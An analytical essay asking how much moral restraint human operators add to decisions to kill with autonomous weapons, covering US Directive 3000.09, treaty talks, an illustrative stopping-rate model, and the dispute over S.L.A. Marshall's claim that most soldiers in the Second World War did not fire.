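# How Much Restraint Human Operators Supply in Decisions to Kill

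## The claim that a human operator adds restraint

For decades armed forces have fielded weapons that find and attack some targets with little human help. Warships carry the American Phalanx gun to shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets. Loitering munitions, a newer kind of drone, stay over an area until they find something to hit. Some software only sifts intelligence to suggest whom or what to attack. As these systems have spread, governments, soldiers and campaigners have argued over how much of the decision to kill should stay with a person.

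A common argument for keeping a person in charge is that people are reluctant to kill and may decline to fire when they see the target, whereas a machine will do whatever its program calls for. This is a factual claim about how often operators hold back and why, so wars, accidents and experiments can all supply evidence for or against it.

### Restraint and the loop

Restraint here means holding back from an attack that somebody has ordered, permitted or recommended. People hold back for many reasons. A rifleman may be frightened, unsure who is moving in the trees, or under instructions to wait until the enemy comes closer. Moral restraint is narrower and comes from unwillingness to do wrong or to kill. Engineers can build some version of the other reasons into a machine, for example by programming it to hold fire beyond a certain range or when its confidence in an identification drops below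 a threshold. Machines supposedly lack the unwillingness to kill, so a soldier who held fire to save ammunition is no evidence for the claim that human operators add moral restraint, even if the delay saved lives.

Writers on military automation describe the operator's position in relation to a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervising person stops it in time. The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, the radio link drops, or the decision takes too long, a weapon with a human on the loop will fire, while one with a human in the loop will not.

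An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The term covers weapons with a supervisor on the loop and weapons that nobody is watching. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. This keeps a human in the loop, at least formally, even when the software chose the target and the person only agreed.

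### The argument in premises

In *Losing Humanity*, a report urging governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively, Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that provide "legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians". The legal checks are the rules of war, which require an attacker to tell civilians from fighters and to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain. The main non-legal check is emotion, which Human Rights Watch considers one of the best safeguards civilians have, because people are less ready to shoot those they can feel for. It quotes the political scientist Armin Krishnan, who wrote that people have a "natural inhibition" against killing or hurting other human beings, so strong that most would sooner die than kill. Human Rights Watch also warns that a dictator's troops may refuse to fire on their own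 people, but robots would not refuse.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People resist killing other people.
2. The resistance survives military training, direct orders and distance from the target.
3. An operator at a console can act on it, so that an attack which would have gone ahead does not.
4. Machines have nothing equivalent.
5. Removing the operator therefore removes restraint.

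A critic can deny any of the first four. The evidence for a general resistance to killing relies heavily on the American army historian S.L.A. Marshall, whose claim that most soldiers in the Second World War never fired their weapons is disputed. Armies train recruits partly to overcome any reluctance to kill, and an operator on another continent does not face the target as a rifleman thirty metres away does. Even an operator who feels strong reluctance may have only seconds to decide, or a superior may overrule the decision. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that robots free of fear and anger could behave better than soldiers.

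Even if every premise is true, the argument shows that an operator adds restraint but not how much. An operator who prevents one wrongful attack in a thousand adds restraint, as does one who prevents nine in ten, and a government choosing between weapons would want to know which it was getting.

Human Rights Watch later made the case more carefully in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report cites a warning about weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights. It applies the warning to policing as well as war. According to the report, a police officer can relate to a suspect as a fellow human being, which helps the officer read the suspect's intentions, and can talk to the suspect so that nobody needs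 to shoot. The report concedes that soldiers and police violate rights too, sometimes egregiously, but argues that people can and do respect the rights of others every day, and can understand and face the consequences when they fail to.

This claim is much weaker than Krishnan's natural inhibition. It requires only that some operators will sometimes refuse to fire where a machine would have fired. It is easier to defend because it does not depend on an inborn resistance or on how most people behave. But a capacity for compassion that operators seldom use at the moment of decision would protect few civilians.

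### Arguments that do not depend on restraint

Much of the case against autonomous weapons would stand even if operators restrained nothing, and the two debates often run together.

The argument from dignity concerns how a person dies. According to Human Rights Watch, a machine cannot understand the value of a human life because it is not a living being, and an algorithm that chooses victims reduces them to data points. Suppose an attentive, well-trained operator approved every single strike for the length of a war. The claim about restraint would have failed for that operator. The argument from dignity would be no weaker than before, because a human being capable of grasping what a death means would still have made each decision. (An operator who clicked "approve" without looking would be another matter, and defenders of the dignity argument can fairly object to that too.)

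Accountability is also separate from restraint. The 2025 report argues that courts would struggle to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable acts of a machine the operator could not understand, and that civil claims against programmers and developers also face obstacles. Victims would then have nobody to pursue. A person who approves attacks gives them someone to pursue, at least in principle, even if that person never rejects one.

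A human in the loop can provide accountability without restraint, as one soldier's account from Afghanistan shows. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told the commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He had supplied no restraint, because all the information he had supported firing.

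Ramos nevertheless concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat because of their judgment. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent from context, whereas a computer compares the scene with statistical patterns. This is also an empirical claim, and it overlaps with the claim about restraint, since an operator who realises that the supposed rifle is a broom will call off the attack. But the operator does so because of doubt about the facts. Better sensors and software could take over some of the work of checking the facts, though they would not replace the operator's moral restraint. Ramos allows that a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009.

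### What present policy asks of the operator

American policy rests on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity* two days earlier. The central rule of the 2023 version is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

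It would be easy to read that as a requirement for a human in the loop. It is no such thing. The Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, presenting the 2023 revision, told reporters that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. The directive works through definitions and reviews instead, and the definitions track the loop arrangements fairly closely:

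| Category in Directive 3000.09 | The operator's part | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or specific target groups | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | Required, except for some defensive uses against materiel |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |

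Senior review requires three high officials to approve the weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces field it. The defensive exceptions cover cases such as a saturation attack on a ship or base, where a person could hardly approve each shot at the incoming missiles or drones in time.

The policy's treatment of semi-autonomous weapons shows how much it relies on the operator. Software may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank them and time the shot. As long as the operator decides which targets to engage, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. The operator may also select a group of targets at once, such as a particular formation of tanks. The Department requires clear feedback on what the system is doing and controls that trained operators can readily understand, but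 it sets no minimum time for the decision and no standard for how many bad proposals an operator should catch.

Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the US military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they are technically able to run without an operator's approval. Only policy requires the human decision in those systems, so a change in the rules would be enough to remove it.

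The rules are also under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter (Gallego 2026) how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command.

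Congress has moved towards writing the human role into law while supporting the weapons themselves. The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a policy on autonomous weapons waivers, which LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists among the act's notable parts. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive for any weapon, according to a summary by ETO, a research project that tracks AI legislation. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next year's act. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and the committee tried to make it more specific. Its draft would require the military to ensure that operators can supervise a system,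 intervene, end an attack and take manual control, and that the system records how it selected targets. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

No international treaty settles the matter. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement with 128 states parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Midway through its review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes drafting that ran into the early hours of 21 November. Successive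 drafts weakened a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, until Russia reportedly objected even to the word "negotiate". The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force undecided. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban.

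Supporters of a treaty want it to guarantee "meaningful human control". In the version that Human Rights Watch proposes, the operator must understand how the system works and be able to intervene, the system must be predictable and reliable, and there must be limits on where, how long and against what it operates. These conditions would help a person see that an attack is wrong and stop it, but they don't affect whether the person would want to. The controls on the Senate committee's list also depend on the operator being willing to intervene.

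### From reluctance to a stopped attack

An operator prevents a wrongful attack only if they notice that something is wrong, they object, and the objection holds. For it to hold, no superior can overrule it, no colleague can carry out the attack instead, and the system must respond in time.

The hardest step depends on the kind of wrong. In a case of mistaken identity, the main difficulty is noticing the error, as it was for Ramos, and even a scrupulous operator may approve the attack in good conscience. When a commander orders soldiers to shoot prisoners, everyone present can see who the victims are, so the outcome depends on whether anyone objects and whether the objection stops the killing.

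The stopping rate is the share of proposed wrongful attacks that the human operator prevents. An illustration with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose that a system proposes 1,000 strikes and that 50 of them are wrongful. The operator notices the problem in 40% of those 50, which is 20 strikes. They object to half of the 20, which leaves 10. Of the objections, 80% hold. The operator has stopped 8 wrongful strikes out of 50:

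0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.16, a stopping rate of 16%.

The other 42 go ahead. None of the three shares looks disgraceful taken singly, but multiplying them yields a small number.

Operators can also cause wrongful attacks by misreading a screen, overriding a correct warning, or acting out of anger or fear. If the operators in the example add 5 wrongful attacks that the system would never have proposed, the total is 47, compared with 50 without an operator, a net reduction of 3. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 5 added attacks constant. All figures are illustrative.

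| Assumption changed | Noticed | Objected to | Stopped | Stopping rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 8 | 16% | 3 |
| Operator notices 20%, not 40% | 10 | 5 | 4 | 8% | −1 |
| 40% of objections hold, not 80% | 20 | 10 | 4 | 8% | −1 |
| Operator objects to everything noticed | 20 | 20 | 16 | 32% | 11 |

Any such calculation assumes, like the fourth premise, that all 50 wrongful strikes would go ahead without an operator. If built-in rules would have blocked some of them, the operator deserves less credit. The stopping rate also leaves out the 950 proposals that were not wrongful. An operator who rejected a random tenth of all proposals would stop about 5 of the 50 wrongful strikes, a rate of 10%, without noticing or objecting to anything, and would also block about 95 legitimate ones. A high stopping rate is evidence of discernment only if the operator lets most legitimate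 strikes through.

Moral restraint mainly affects the middle step, the operator's willingness to object. Even when the operator objects to every wrongful strike they notice, as in the last row of the table, 34 of the 50 still go ahead.

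## Marshall's claim that most soldiers did not fire

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), S.L.A. Marshall wrote that only about one man in seven in an average American infantry company used a weapon during a fight. He believed that many of the others held back because of an unconscious resistance to killing. For the next forty years, historians as eminent as John Keegan and Max Hastings repeated his figures without citing a second source.

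Marshall had worked on newspapers in El Paso and Detroit before the army made him a major and sent him to its new Historical Section. He covered the landings on Makin and Kwajalein in the Pacific, reached Britain in late June 1944 and ended the war as chief historian of the European theatre. Few people had talked to so many men just out of combat, and readers took his numbers on trust.

### What the figures meant

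Marshall used the term "ratio of fire" for the share of soldiers in a fight who use their weapons, and he gave more than one figure for it. *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot*, a 1989 American Heritage article by the historian Fredric Smoler, quotes the main passages. Marshall advises a commander to assume that no more than a quarter of his men "will ever strike a real blow". The other 75%, he writes, "will not fire or will not persist in firing", even in well-trained and experienced units. He also gives a lower figure, which he says came from his interviews, that on average "not more than 15 per cent of the men had actually fired" during "an entire engagement". For the most aggressive companies, he put the figure at one man in four. A man counted as having fired if he used a rifle, carbine, grenade, bazooka or machine gun even once.

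These numbers are hard to reconcile. Marshall's figure for men who keep firing is higher than his figure for men who fire at all, even though the first group is a subset of the second. However, he offers the higher figure as a ceiling and the 15% as an average.

Marshall was also imprecise about the period his figure covered. The 15% refers to a single engagement, but elsewhere he describes non-firing as a trait of the men, who "may face danger but they will not fight". Among later writers, Hastings took the figure to mean 15% "in any given action", while Smoler summarized the claim as most soldiers never firing at all.

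Suppose 15% of a company fires in each of ten engagements. If the same men fire every time, 85% of the company never fires. If each man has an independent 15% chance of firing in each engagement, only about 20% never fire (0.85^10). Marshall could not tell these cases apart, as the Canadian military historian Robert Engen (2011) points out in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*. Marshall rarely spent more than a few days with a company and could not go back to the same men after their next battle, so even flawless records would have covered thousands of soldiers in one action each. A fixed aversion in most men ought to look more like the first case, and a shortage of visible targets more like the second.

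### A resistance the soldier does not know about

Marshall offered several explanations for why most soldiers did not fire. He wrote that a minority does most of the work in battle, as in any workshop or office. He also thought that fear paralyzes the infantryman, and that civilian upbringing has taught him a "fear of aggression" so deep that it "stays his trigger finger". Later writers on killing have relied most on a stronger claim, quoted by Engen, that even the healthy man who can bear the strain of combat has "such an inner and usually unrealized resistance toward killing a fellow man" that he will not choose to take a life if he can avoid it.

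Of these explanations, only the aversion to aggression and killing would count as moral restraint. An "unrealized" aversion is hard to test because a soldier who does not know that he resists killing cannot report it to an interviewer. A show of hands might establish who fired, but Marshall would still have had to infer why the others did not. He did appeal to outside evidence. History News Network's *Why Does the NYT Continue to Cite Historian S.L.A. Marshall* quotes him as writing that army psychiatrists had found fear of killing to be the most common cause of "battle failure", but the quotation does not identify a particular study.

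### The group interviews and the battle on Makin

Marshall devised his method on Makin, an atoll in the Gilbert Islands that American troops captured in November 1943. Japanese soldiers repeatedly attacked two American companies through one night, but the perimeter held, according to Parker Chapman's *The "Saki Night" Battle*. By morning nobody could say how the parts of the fight fitted together. Marshall had the commanders assemble the survivors and questioned them as a group for several hours a day over four days. Anyone could correct anyone else, regardless of rank. Marshall wrote that every fact of the fight could be recovered, like the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle.

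He claimed to have done the same with about 400 infantry companies in the Pacific and Europe. His grandson, the journalist John Douglas Marshall, writes in *Reconciliation Road* that *Men Against Fire* describes a "systematic collection of the data" on firing, by "a showing of hands" and questions about rounds used.

If Marshall's ratio of fire came from anywhere, it most likely came from Makin, since no one disputes that he held interviews there. Yet the army's own history of the battle reports too much shooting. Two of Marshall's colleagues in the Historical Division edited that history and partly rewrote it from his manuscript. Its chapter on the second day, *The Drive Eastward*, describes "trigger-happy" men firing aimlessly around one of the landing beaches. Just after daylight an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, and troops across the area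 opened fire on trees and bushes. He then admitted that he had seen no enemy and had only heard firing. Officers shouted orders to stop, but the men kept firing until the officers went to each of them individually.

Smoler treats this as the exact opposite of what Marshall published. That slightly overstates the contrast, since the panic broke out early in the battle and among different troops from the companies whose night fight Marshall reconstructed. A force can include both men who fire wildly at trees and men who never fire. But the episode does show that inexperienced soldiers were capable of firing when they believed people were in front of them.

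The same chapter also gives an ordinary reason for holding fire. On the first night the Americans were under orders to keep absolute silence, even chewing handkerchiefs to stifle their coughs. Japanese soldiers called out in English and dropped firecrackers to make them shoot, then aimed at the muzzle flashes. On the second night Company B was told to throw grenades and not fire rifles. A man who did not fire his rifle that night may have been obeying orders and staying alive. This is fire discipline, the trained and deliberate withholding of fire until it will be effective, and Marshall did not count it separately.

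In Ford, Engen and colleagues' *SLAM-FEST* (2021), a podcast discussion from the US Army War College, Engen recalls a passage about Makin in Marshall's memoirs. By Engen's account, Marshall's overwhelming impression there was that the soldiers were firing too much, but he played this down because he thought the real problem was that they fired too little. If Engen is right, Marshall had reached that conclusion before he interviewed anyone in Europe.

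### Why the interviews could not have happened as described

In December 1988, Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, published the most damaging examination of the book in a British military journal. Smoler's article brought Spiller's criticism to a general audience three months later.

Spiller noted that the number of companies Marshall said he had interviewed changed from about 400 in the book to 603 in lectures at Leavenworth and "something over 500" by 1957. By Marshall's own standard, reconstructing one day of combat took two to four days of questioning per company. By Spiller's most generous calculation, Marshall would have finished 400 such interviews in October or November 1946, more than a year after the war ended and about when he was writing the book. That calculation also assumes that he asked about firing in every interview.

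The sum is easy to check roughly. About 315 days passed between Marshall's arrival in Britain and the German surrender in May 1945.

| Companies interviewed | Where the number comes from | Days needed at two days each | Days needed at four days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 400 | *Men Against Fire* | 800 | 1,600 |
| Over 500 | Marshall in 1957 | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| 603 | Marshall's Leavenworth lectures | 1,206 | 2,412 |
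| Perhaps 100 | John Westover, his wartime assistant | 200 | 400 |

Marshall could have interviewed between 80 and 160 companies in Europe if he never rested or travelled, and Westover's guess of a hundred falls within that range. Westover also thought that Marshall had read some 500 interviews by the historians who worked under him. Adding those to the hundred comes close to the largest of Marshall's totals, which may explain how he arrived at it. But reading those interviews was not the same as asking the companies himself who had fired.

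Spiller also found no sign in Marshall's letters that he was collecting statistics, and no calculations in the surviving field notebooks that could have produced a percentage. Marshall said that he had filled about 800 notebooks, but the historian John Whiteclay Chambers (2003) reports in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* that only a few have been found, all in the army's archive at Carlisle, Pennsylvania. According to the guide to Marshall's papers in El Paso, he gave most of his notes to Carlisle, but Carlisle does not appear to have them. Historians who worked in the same theatre left no evidence of a ratio close to his. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

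He overstated his case when he told Smoler that he had found no suggestion of company-level interviews anywhere in Europe. John Douglas Marshall later found a record of one among the El Paso papers, signed by 22 men of Company M, 116th Infantry, who had landed on D-Day. It was one of two reports, unsigned by the interviewers, that Westover attributed to himself and, with near certainty, to S.L.A. Marshall. So company-level interviews did take place, though this one was held about three months after the fighting. The discovery does not support the ratio of fire, because an interview with a company is not evidence that anybody counted who had fired.

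### What the men who travelled with Marshall remembered

Westover shared a jeep, a tent and at times a foxhole with Marshall for more than a year, and he usually attended the interviews. He told Spiller that he could not recall Marshall ever asking soldiers whether they had fired. According to Spiller, Westover also could not remember Marshall mentioning ratios of weapon use in their many private conversations.

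After Smoler's article appeared, Westover defended Marshall, his former chief, in a letter that the magazine printed as *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. He agreed that Marshall had not asked soldiers whether they had fired. "Of course he didn't," he wrote, since asking a group of soldiers which of them had fired the day before would be about as reliable as asking schoolchildren which of them had brushed their teeth. But he now insisted that he and Marshall had discussed privately how many men fired.

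John Douglas Marshall drove to Tucson to ask Westover about the discrepancy and showed him a letter in which Spiller said that Westover had changed his story. Westover blamed an unexpected telephone call on a day when he felt ill. That explanation is unconvincing, because Spiller later sent him the draft and Westover let the statements stand. His memory of the private conversations is therefore weak evidence either way. But he consistently said that S.L.A. Marshall did not ask soldiers in the interviews whether they had fired, although Marshall's book says that he counted hands. Westover admired Marshall and had every reason to say the opposite. He was usually present at the interviews, though he could have missed some because the two men occasionally worked with separate groups thirty yards apart.

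Frank Brennan, a lieutenant in Korea, saw Marshall use his interview method there in the spring of 1953. He escorted Marshall to front-line units at least two or three times, including around the battle of Pork Chop Hill. In a 2001 interview with Chambers, Brennan described about half a dozen tired enlisted men in a sandbagged bunker, with no officers present. Marshall asked open questions, such as where they had been and what they had seen, and fitted their answers together. He made a few cryptic notes on a stenographer's pad. Each session lasted an hour or two.

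Brennan thought this was a very good way to reconstruct a small action. He had read *Men Against Fire* during his training, so he was listening for Marshall to ask whether soldiers had fired. He remembered firing coming up "incidentally", but in a later telephone call he told Chambers that Marshall occasionally asked about it directly. Brennan had also asked Marshall whether the percentages in the book were supportable. At first he recalled Marshall assuring him that they were. When Chambers pressed him on whether anyone had tried to quantify them, he was no longer sure he had received a definite answer.

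A memory of Korea from almost half a century earlier cannot establish what Marshall did in Normandy, but it suggests how he could have seen 400 groups in Europe, if each session took two hours. But each session would have been a chat with six men about what they saw, and nobody could derive a company's ratio of fire from that. Chambers concludes that Marshall's ratio was "probably a guess", chosen because he wanted a dramatic statistic.

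Marshall certainly tended to embellish. He wrote in his memoirs that in Korea he had a staff, a van, a helicopter and three sergeants to assist him. Brennan remembered only himself, a jeep and sometimes a driver.

### The riflemen's objections

Harold Leinbaugh commanded Company K of the 333rd Infantry through most of its fighting in Europe and later worked for the FBI. When he found respected historians quoting the ratio of fire, he set out to trace its source, and his inquiries prompted Spiller to write up his own doubts. Leinbaugh also obtained Marshall's First World War records. Marshall had claimed to be the youngest officer in the American force in France and to have led troops in combat as a teenager. The records showed that he received his commission in April 1919, five months after the armistice, and that his regiment had been repairing roads and building delousing stations. Even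 Westover said this surprised him.

Leinbaugh's main objection was that an army like the one Marshall described could not have functioned. He asked how many six-man patrols a company would have to send out before it got one or two men willing to shoot. If each man independently had Marshall's 15% chance of firing, a six-man patrol would have no firer about 38% of the time. Leinbaugh thought that whole platoons could easily have none, which is wrong for a full platoon of about forty men, where the chance is well under 1%. But platoons were seldom full. An officer from Leinbaugh's regiment, in a letter in American Heritage's *Marshall Continued*, recalled leading fewer than fifteen men for weeks at a time. With fifteen men, the chance of no firer is about 9%, and the expected number of firers is about two. Company K took more than 150 prisoners in its first battle, at Geilenkirchen on the German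 border, which would be hard to explain if only a handful of its men had been shooting.

Other veterans accepted that riflemen often did not fire but did not think it strange. A rifleman who had served under General Patton wrote in another of the *Marshall Continued* letters that low firing could well be true, but "it wasn't refusal to fight". He remembered that everyone was eager for a target and the Germans would not show themselves. He added that a soldier who fires his rifle has to clean it afterwards. A third correspondent went into the line near Strasbourg on Christmas Eve 1944 with a carbine and no ammunition. He remembered that intelligence officers asked each man of a returning patrol whether he had fired and were disappointed by the answers, but never asked whether anyone had seen the enemy.

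Leinbaugh also estimated that about 11,500 of the division's 13,000 men would have had no occasion to shoot on a given day. An attacking division keeps a regiment in reserve, each attacking regiment keeps back a battalion, and so on down to the reserve platoon of the leading company. Marshall was writing about companies in contact with the enemy, so his figures would have excluded most of those men, but they might have included the reserve platoon.

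Engen lists fear, exhaustion, malingering, informal truces, poor terrain, fire discipline and direct orders as competing explanations for why soldiers did not fire. He writes that wartime documents support each of these, whereas the evidence for an inborn resistance to killing is indirect and usually ambiguous. Most of these explanations do not involve moral restraint, and some involve no restraint at all, since a soldier with no target or no ammunition cannot attack.

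### The case for the observation without the number

Westover made the best defence of Marshall by abandoning the statistics. He wrote that Marshall was "an intuitive thinker" who was wrong to put a figure on something he could not measure, but whose generalisations held "the essence of truth". Westover had won a Silver Star in North Africa and seen American divisions when they were new to battle. He too believed that a large share of American soldiers were not aggressive. He had met men who skulked, men who moved only under direct orders, and some who would rather go to the guardhouse or a psychiatric ward than face fire.

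He was not the only officer to say so. Chambers counts General William DePuy, who had fought in Normandy, and the wartime army historian Hugh Cole among Marshall's supporters. One reader, in American Heritage's *Marshall, Pro And Con*, noted that officers fresh from combat had accepted the premise in 1947 and asked why the protests came only forty years later. Another, in *Marshall Continued*, argued that Marshall was describing Western citizen armies in general and had never singled out Americans. That may answer Leinbaugh's sense of insult, but it takes the claim further beyond the evidence, because the soldiers Marshall interviewed in the Second World War were American.

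F.D.G. Williams's 1990 monograph for the army's training command examines Marshall's influence on the army. Marshall's critics and admirers largely agree about that influence. Even Spiller credited him with popularising the after-action interview and with lasting contributions to the understanding of combat. Williams also reprints the instructions on company interviews that Marshall wrote for field historians in June 1944, which at least show that he had a method and taught it. Matthew Ford, in the discussion with Engen and colleagues, adds that Marshall's claim was useful whether or not it was true. Engineers already knew that infantrymen shot badly, and the claim helped them argue for automatic weapons over the objections of officers who took pride in marksmanship.

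The testimony of later officers is hard to weigh because Marshall's influence was so wide. *Men Against Fire* was required reading when Brennan trained at Fort Benning, and an officer who learned there that most men do not fire would have been primed to notice the ones who did not. Spiller told *American Heritage* about an inexperienced American lieutenant in Vietnam in 1971 who jumped up during an ambush and emptied his magazine. The lieutenant explained that he had learned in training that only a quarter of troops fire, so he had to set an example.

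Two senior officers also gave accounts that conflict with Marshall's. Harry Kinnard, who took part in all of the 101st Airborne's operations in the war, said that failure to fire had never come to his attention as a problem. James Gavin, who commanded the 82nd Airborne, said that all of his infantry fired. Gavin's claim is as absolute as Marshall's and no better documented.

The reports that John Douglas Marshall found in El Paso are stronger evidence, because a historian wrote them during the war. One describes men who "froze on the beach, wretched with seasickness and fear" on D-Day, while most of the survivors struggled to the foot of a hill with no firepower. Engen, though sceptical, also accepts that some wartime reports independent of S.L.A. Marshall, most of them American, treated non-firing as a problem.

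This evidence supports the observation that many soldiers did not fire, but weakens the explanation that they were sparing the enemy. The men on the beach and the soldiers Westover describes did not fire because they were ill, terrified or determined to stay out of danger.

### What Marshall's evidence can still support

Marshall's word alone makes it reasonable to believe that some American infantrymen went through a fight without firing when they could have, and that this happened often enough for an experienced observer to think it a serious fault. His account does not support any percentage, but discrediting his figures does not show that most men did fire. When the dispute broke out, the editor of American Heritage stood by Smoler's article but told reporters, "We don't know what the truth is," according to History News Network.

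Marshall's opinion is the only evidence that soldiers held their fire because they did not want to kill. He may have been right about some of them, but he had no way to distinguish them from men who were afraid or had nothing to shoot at. In his account, the willing minority did the shooting and the attack went on, so the men who did not fire would have spared an enemy only where nobody else fired at him.

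As Engen summarises *Men Against Fire*, Marshall claimed that individual riflemen failed to fire, but that men on machine guns and other crew-operated weapons fired reliably. A console operator who works beside colleagues on a shared weapon is more like a member of a machine-gun crew than a lone rifleman. Even if all of Marshall's figures were correct, there would be little reason to expect that operator to hold back.

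## Other counts of who fired, from Canada to Vietnam

Between 1942 and 1987, other investigators studied how British, Canadian and American infantrymen used their weapons. Their evidence does not depend on the interviews that Marshall said he held in the Second World War. They collected officers' complaints, reports on weapons, one observer's impressions and veterans' memories, but none of them watched a battle and counted who fired. Most of their evidence points to far more shooting than Marshall described.

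### What Canadian officers complained about

In 1944 and 1945 the Canadian army sent battle experience questionnaires to infantry officers who had returned to Britain from the fighting on the continent. Captains, majors and lieutenant-colonels completed the forms within a few weeks of leaving combat, for readers inside the army, according to *Against A Noble Lie*, Book and Sword's review of Engen's later book on the subject. The forms had detailed questions about weapon use, co-operation with other arms and general effectiveness in combat, according to Engen's *Canadians Against Fire* (2008).

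Engen read 161 of the forms for the book. No officer complained that his men fired too little or that many of them stayed out of the fight. Officers who commented on the amount of fire usually thought there was too much. Inexperienced troops were too frightened to hold back and shot at shadows and noises, which gave away their position and let the Germans take cover or call in artillery. They also fired without checking who was in front of them, and sometimes killed civilians or soldiers on their own side whom nobody had ordered them to shoot.

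The forms cannot be used to calculate a Canadian ratio of fire. They had no question about what share of the men had fired, and an officer who volunteered that most of his company had done nothing would have been reporting his own failure. A major with a hundred men spread along hedges and ditches could not have watched each of them. Complaints about the volume of fire are also weak evidence of how many men fired, since twenty nervous riflemen can make a company sound trigger-happy while eighty others lie still. The reviewer at Book and Sword, who admires the book, adds that Engen seems to want to defend the honour of the Canadian infantryman.

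The officers' silence is still some evidence against Marshall's figures. They were writing privately about what had gone wrong, and they freely criticised the Sten submachine gun. If four in five riflemen had not used their weapons, it would be strange for 161 infantry officers to leave it out. Engen concludes that, at the least, Marshall's figures do not apply to the Canadians.

Weapons specialists had a better chance to notice if men were not firing. The Weapons Technical Staff Field Force, a British organisation with a Canadian wing, sent teams to find out how infantrymen used and misused their weapons and what broke. It began with the Eighth Army in North Africa in 1942. Between June 1944 and May 1945 its teams studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, about as many companies as Marshall's assistant thought Marshall had interviewed. They questioned private soldiers as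 well as officers. As far as Engen could establish, they found no sign that large numbers of men were failing to take part. He concedes that the absence of such comments is not positive evidence, but a staff whose job was to study small arms would have had good reason to report that most of them went unused.

Some of the evidence against Marshall is American. The social psychologist Samuel Stouffer and his team surveyed soldiers about the mistakes that inexperienced men made in combat. Shooting before they could see a target was a far more common fault among replacements than freezing or lacking aggression, and Stouffer attributed it to nervousness. Experienced men made all these errors much less often. Engen also found praise for fire discipline or criticism of excessive shooting in some of the American wartime reports that describe non-firing as a problem. The same army, or even the same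 company on different days, could have had soldiers who fired too little and soldiers who fired too much.

### Training men to wait

The Canadians fought by British doctrine, under which infantrymen were to hold their fire until it would do the most damage. In places the manuals discouraged riflemen from firing at all. A 1944 handbook for Canadian instructors quoted an estimate that it had taken 75,000 rounds of small-arms ammunition to cause one casualty in the First World War, and concluded that accuracy mattered rather than volume of fire.

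Senior officers gave practical reasons for holding fire. In March 1943 Lieutenant-General Harry Crerar, who commanded a Canadian corps, passed on what officers back from North Africa had told him, that troops in action for the first time always opened fire too soon. They hit nothing, revealed their position and ran short of ammunition when they needed it. An army training memorandum of May 1944 told the soldier to wait, and wait again, even if he was "frantically excited". In the attack, commanders wanted men to keep moving and bypass pockets of Germans without exchanging fire.

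Many units seem to have followed this advice, at least in defence. The weapons teams reported in May 1945 that fields of view had been short from the Normandy hedgerows to the German plains, and that Canadian units tried to surprise attackers by holding fire until they were near. Other units ignored it. Some routinely fired recklessly, and some platoon and company commanders let their men scavenge extra automatic weapons from wrecked vehicles. Rifle sections also had to be able to produce heavy fire when a plan called for it, so Engen is unsure how serious a problem the excess was.

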